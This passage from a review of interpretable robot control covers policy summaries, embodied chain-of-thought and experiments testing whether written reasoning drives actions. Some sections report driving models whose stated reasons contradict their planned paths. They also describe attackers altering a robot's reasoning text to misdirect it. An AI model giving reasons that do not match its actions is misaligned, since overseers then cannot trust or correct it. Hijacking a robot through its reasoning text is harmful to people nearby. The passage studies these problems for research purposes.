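| Brittle sensing and execution | The grammar did worse on harder locks; most TiPToP failures came from unstable grasps | Yes |
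| Data | 50 demonstrations against 300; none against 350 hours | Yes |
| Computing | 0.85 MJ of training energy against 68.5 | Yes, on one simulated task |
| Unreadable decisions | Shen and colleagues state that failures of end-to-end models are hard to diagnose | No |

The data figures slightly understate how much data the planners need. TiPToP needs no robot demonstrations, but it depends on several large vision models trained by others on huge image collections. If one of these models mistakes a packet of nuts for crackers, a robot asked for crackers will serve the nuts.

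Unreadable decisions are the drawback most relevant to a robot's user, but there is little evidence about them. Shen and colleagues showed that a planner's failures can be traced to its separate parts by doing so for TiPToP, but they did not compare how long engineers took to diagnose failures in each system. Duggan and colleagues describe symbolic planning as interpretable but did not show their plans to anyone. Edmonds and colleagues did measure what people learned from each display, though a picture of forces in red and green is only one way to present a neural network.

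Both main comparisons leave out engineering time. The 34 minutes of training in the Tufts experiment do not include labelling states or building the detector. Edmonds and colleagues designed each of Baxter's basic actions by hand and do not say how long it took. For a factory that repeats one job for years, a few weeks of such work may be a small expense. A household robot could face a new job every day, and someone would have to add any symbols it lacked for that job.

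## Learned controllers made readable through policy summaries and written reasoning

A learned controller can take on a new task without anyone adding symbols for it, but engineers then need another way to describe its behaviour. They can fit a description to what the controller does, or train it to write out its next steps before it moves.

### A short rule for a learned policy

A controller's policy specifies what it does in each state. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, presented algorithms that describe a policy in words, whether it consists of hand-written conditions, a table of learned values or a deep neural network. They included hand-written programs because co-workers may learn little about a robot's behaviour even when they can inspect its code.

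The method needs a vocabulary of named predicates, such as "box near", each of which is true or false in a given state. A program notes which predicates hold when the robot takes a certain action, then fits a short rule that separates those states from the rest. Suppose a learned controller steers a small robot around boxes, and an engineer records 200 moments (the figures are illustrative):

| Box near? | Battery low? | Moments | Robot turned left |
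|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 120 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 54 | 54 |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | 0 |

The simplest useful rule is "I turn left when a box is near". It is right for 194 of the 200 moments, or 97 per cent. But it is wrong every time a box is near and the battery is low, because the robot then turns right, towards its charger. Such moments are rare, so they barely lower the overall score. Adding "and the battery is not low" corrects the rule. With 20 predicates, however, a rule that covers every exception may be too long to listen to, so the programmer has to give up some accuracy.

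Hayes and Shah's system also answers questions about particular situations. A user could learn about the exception by asking what the robot does near a box when its battery is low, but few people would think to ask unless they already suspected one.

A longer rule does not help if the network reacts to something that has no predicate. If every box in the records cast a shadow, the network may have learned to turn left at shadows. In that case, the rule "box near" would fit the records perfectly, but the robot would also turn left at a curtain's shadow and might drive into a box in diffuse light. The decision tree that Gavriilidis and colleagues fitted to surface vehicles in 2023 has the same weakness because it was also learned from records of behaviour.

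### Reasoning written before each movement

In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a vision-language-action model to write down its reasoning before it moves. "Chain of thought" is the usual name for this step-by-step text, and "embodied" means that it also covers what the camera shows and where the arm is. The model always writes the same six parts in the same order.

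| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction in other words | Pick up the screwdriver. |
| Plan | All the steps | Move to the screwdriver, grasp it, lift it. |
| Subtask | The current step and a reason for it | The gripper is empty, so move to the screwdriver. |
| Move | A direction and a reason for it | The screwdriver is to the left, so move left. |
| Gripper | Its position in the image | 112, 87 |
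| Objects | Their names and outlines in the image | Screwdriver: 40, 90 to 75, 110 |

After the written reasoning, the model outputs a movement as seven tokens, each of which stands for one of 256 values. Tokens are the small units in which a language model produces text, and each one can depend on all the tokens before it. The movement can therefore depend on the written reasoning, but it can also depend directly on the camera image and the instruction, which are still inputs.

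For the 60,000 training demonstrations, object detectors found the positions, a program worked out the directions from the recorded movements, and the language model Gemini 1.0 wrote a plan and reasons to match. The controller therefore learned to imitate reasons written afterwards by another model, rather than by the people who had steered the arm.

The reasoning still improved performance. Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per model on a real arm, many of them with unfamiliar objects or instructions:

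| What the model writes | Success, familiar camera position | Success, unfamiliar camera position |
|---|---|---|
| Only the movement | 44% | 30% |
| Reasoning about subtasks, then the movement | 48% | 48% |
| All six parts, then the movement | 66% | 64% |

The directions and image coordinates added 16 to 18 percentage points. A bystander would probably find them the least interesting part of the text, but they can help an engineer. When the robot reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, for example, the text showed that the model had labelled the hammer "screwdriver". Zawalski and colleagues caution that the model could write one plan and then deviate from it, although the text and the movements usually agreed.

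*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a model that uses written reasoning to control three kinds of robot, including a humanoid. The model writes its next step and a description of the motion, adds both to its input and then moves. In a published example, the humanoid is packing a bag when a water bottle slips from its right hand and lands near its left. The next text the model writes is about picking up the bottle with the left hand.

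The team reports a "sizable improvement" in progress on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. It attributes the gain to dividing a hard problem into two easier ones. The model first turns the task into short commands, such as moving the gripper closer to the clothes, and then turns each command into movement. The team also argues that the text lets people predict the robot's next steps and strengthens their trust, but supports this with examples, not a user study.

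### Faster reasoning and reasoning without words

Writing out its reasoning slowed the 2024 model, which had to produce about 350 tokens for each movement instead of seven. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about five seconds per step when this method runs on a single graphics card, long enough for the R5's planner to go through its plan 40 times.

Duan and colleagues reduced the delay to 0.7 seconds by having the model write all parts of its reasoning in parallel, using the text from earlier steps, and start the movement without waiting for the new text. Average success on four sets of simulated tasks rose from 70 to 78 per cent.

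The text that the model writes at a given step cannot affect the movement at that step, because the model produces both in parallel. If somebody moves a cup, a display could show the cup's new position beside a movement based on the old one. The display would have to show the older text to match what the movement was based on. In the tasks that depended most on where objects were, success fell from 83 to 75 per cent when the movement no longer waited for the text, and Duan and colleagues suspect that this mismatch in timing was the cause.

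In *Mind to Hand*, the Astribot Team (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a two-armed robot's movements more consistent with its written reasoning.

Some newer models reason in latent states, which are lists of numbers inside the network, instead of in readable text. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) cites several from 2026, including *Latent Reasoning VLA* and *Fast-ThinkAct*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "verbalizable latent planning". If a program later puts such states into words, someone has to check that the words match the states, much as with a policy summary.

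### Testing whether the text moves the arm

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), Foutter, Cercola and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model selects its action. The gains from written reasoning show only that it is functional. The network might work out the text and the movement separately from the same camera image, and the two would then agree even though the text had no effect on the movement.

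An experimenter can test whether a model's written reasoning determines its actions by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. If a driving model's reasoning is faithful, replacing "keep to the lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right. Love and colleagues' causal model of a behaviour tree relies on the same kind of intervention.

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained a model on some examples with written reasoning and some without, so that it could act either way. On a standard set of simulated tasks, it succeeded about 90 per cent of the time without writing anything, roughly the same as a model that wrote out its reasoning at every step. Meaningless filler tokens brought no improvement, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning. On a real robot arm, however, the model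 that wrote out its reasoning did best.

Much of the gain therefore seems to come from what the network learns by writing reasons during training, and less from the reasons it writes while controlling the robot. Chen and colleagues had trained their model to work without written reasons, so this does not show that a model ignores the reasons it does write.

### A stove and a box of cream cheese

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the text more directly. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes its reasoning as plain text and then produces ten small movements before processing a new camera image. The ten simulated tasks, such as turning on a stove, all take place in the same scene, so the camera image does not show which one the user wants.

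A program replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each of the four combinations ran 600 times, and a run counted as a success only if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with wrong objects | 76.5% |
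| Wrong objects | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct text inserted at every step | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same instructions and starting positions and differ only in the reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8), and success improved in all ten tasks. This is strong evidence that the text affects what this model does. If the text only repeated what the image already determined, replacing it would have made no difference.

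But the text is only part of the cause. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but the gap was 38 points. In the second row, the robot completed the user's task in about three-quarters of the runs even though its reasoning named the wrong object. Someone reading that text would have expected the robot to reach for the cream cheese but would have seen it turn on the stove.

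That row may understate the text's influence. Most of the names the program could insert belonged to objects that were not in the scene, so the robot often could not have followed the altered text. Trinh and colleagues looked at five of these runs for a single task. Two failed, and in both the robot went for the object that the altered text named.

The inserted text was also fed to the model slightly differently from the model's own text, with its start and end markers doubled. This may have changed the size of the effects, but it cannot explain why success shifted towards the original task, which was named only in the inserted text.

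How much the text matters depends on the task. In an earlier round, wrong reasoning lowered success by 19 points on these ten tasks but by only 3 to 6 points on three other sets, where more of the goal can be inferred from the scene. If there is only one sensible thing to do with the objects on a table, the robot may do it regardless of what it has written.

How closely a robot's actions follow its written reasoning also depends on the model. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues that paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for another. One model, GraspVLA, carried out the task described in the reasoning in 94 per cent of trials and never carried out the task in the instruction.

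### Correction and attack

When a robot's written reasoning affects its movement, a person can correct the robot by changing the text. In the 2024 study, Zawalski and colleagues let a person interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match, and the robot kept the new version for five steps. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent. Two models without written reasoning improved less when similar corrections were given in their instructions.

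An attacker who can change the text before the robot moves could misdirect the robot in the same way. According to Trinh and colleagues, current safeguards such as instruction filters and human approval check what the user asks for but not the model's reasoning. Robots with written plans are also vulnerable. The R5 accepts changes to its plan over wifi while it drives, so its owner would have to protect that connection.

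### Slowing down in words only

In Foutter and colleagues' driving models, the text and the planned path often disagreed. The model describes the scene, gives a reason for its next manoeuvre, names the manoeuvre and then plans a path. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge about 20,000 scenes from German roads. These are the results for three versions of the same model:

| Training | Stated reason fits the path | Every checked link is consistent |
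|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 43% | 28% |
| Then practice with rewards for an accurate path | 59% | 43% |
| Then practice with rewards for accuracy and consistency | 71% | 61% |

Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, called Pinocchio, to reward consistency by looking for contradictions between the scene, the reasoning and the path. Rewarding consistency made the average path error about 4 per cent larger than rewarding accuracy alone did.

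They also edited 66 scenes to add a hazard such as a fire or a falling cyclist. In one scene, the version rewarded only for accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking.

The version trained with Pinocchio gave a suitable reason and a matching path in five of these scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo. Foutter and colleagues describe this two-scene difference as a 1.6-fold improvement. Gemini both added the hazards and judged the responses, and the cars never drove the planned paths, so the figures are weak evidence of safety on a road.

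Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect agreement between the text and the path would not show that the network uses the text to choose the path. The network could compute the path directly from the image and write matching text beside it. Training for consistency might make this harder to notice by removing the contradictions that now reveal it.

### The step that the planner executes

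The text of a plan trace does not need to influence the robot, because the log only records the step that the planner is running. Changing "Emergency Avoid" to "Roam" in the R5's log would not affect how the robot drives. If someone removed Emergency Avoid from the plan, the robot would stop backing away from boxes and the entry would disappear from the log.

In DeepThinkVLA, the written reasoning is one of several inputs to the robot's actions, and its influence varies, so a reader can't tell whether a given sentence determined the movement that followed. An experimenter can estimate the text's influence over hundreds of runs, but a person standing beside the robot sees only one run and can't make that estimate.

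Written reasoning covers things that a plan trace leaves out, such as the choice between left and right, which the R5 makes inside a skill. The 2024 model outputs a reason for each direction, although it may not be the real one. It also outputs the location where it detected each object. If a planner relied on a detector that mistook a hammer for a screwdriver, the planner's trace might read "grasp screwdriver: success". A viewer who saw an outline labelled "screwdriver" around the hammer would notice the mistake immediately.

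### A readable planner above learned skills

Some designs let a planner choose the steps and trained networks carry them out. In the neuro-symbolic controller from the Towers of Hanoi comparison, a small network handles the details of gripping and placing a block, while a program can report each step's name, preconditions and purpose from the PDDL plan.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a similar division of labour, with a language model replacing the planner. This model, the orchestrator, breaks a request into steps and sends each one in ordinary words to the action model, which it calls as a tool. It uses camera images to determine when to start the next step. If asked to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator might look up the weather forecast and send the command "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The previous generation, presented in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), could also control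 a robot by writing program code, which a programmer can read as a plan.

On eight long tasks, the action model by itself achieved a progress score of at most 44 per cent, while the combination often came close to 80. The team also compared two orchestrators and sorted the failed subtasks by cause:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model for robots |
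|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model did not complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The readable commands between the two models make such a breakdown possible. If the command was right but the jacket is on the floor, the engineer should look at the action model. But the causes are not fully separate. The action model also failed less often with the better orchestrator, perhaps because it received clearer commands.

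A PDDL planner checks each step's preconditions and can search for alternatives to answer a contrastive question, but someone has to define or label the predicates, and "suitable for London in the rain" would be hard to define. An orchestrator needs no such definitions, but nothing guarantees that its plan is valid. Its command to the action model is a reliable record of what it requested, but its reasons for the request are text from a neural network, and somebody would have to test them in the same way as DeepThinkVLA's.

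Neither planner makes the skill itself readable, and a learned skill may not carry out the planned step, as when π0 headed for the wrong platform in the Towers of Hanoi. To keep the log from misleading people in such cases, a designer can add a separate detector that compares the result of each step with its planned effect. The log would then read "place block in the middle: failed, block on the right". An engineer could also fit a policy summary to one skill at a time. A few predicates may be enough to describe when a skill for placing blocks misses its target, and the engineer can check the summary by setting up the states in which it predicts a miss.
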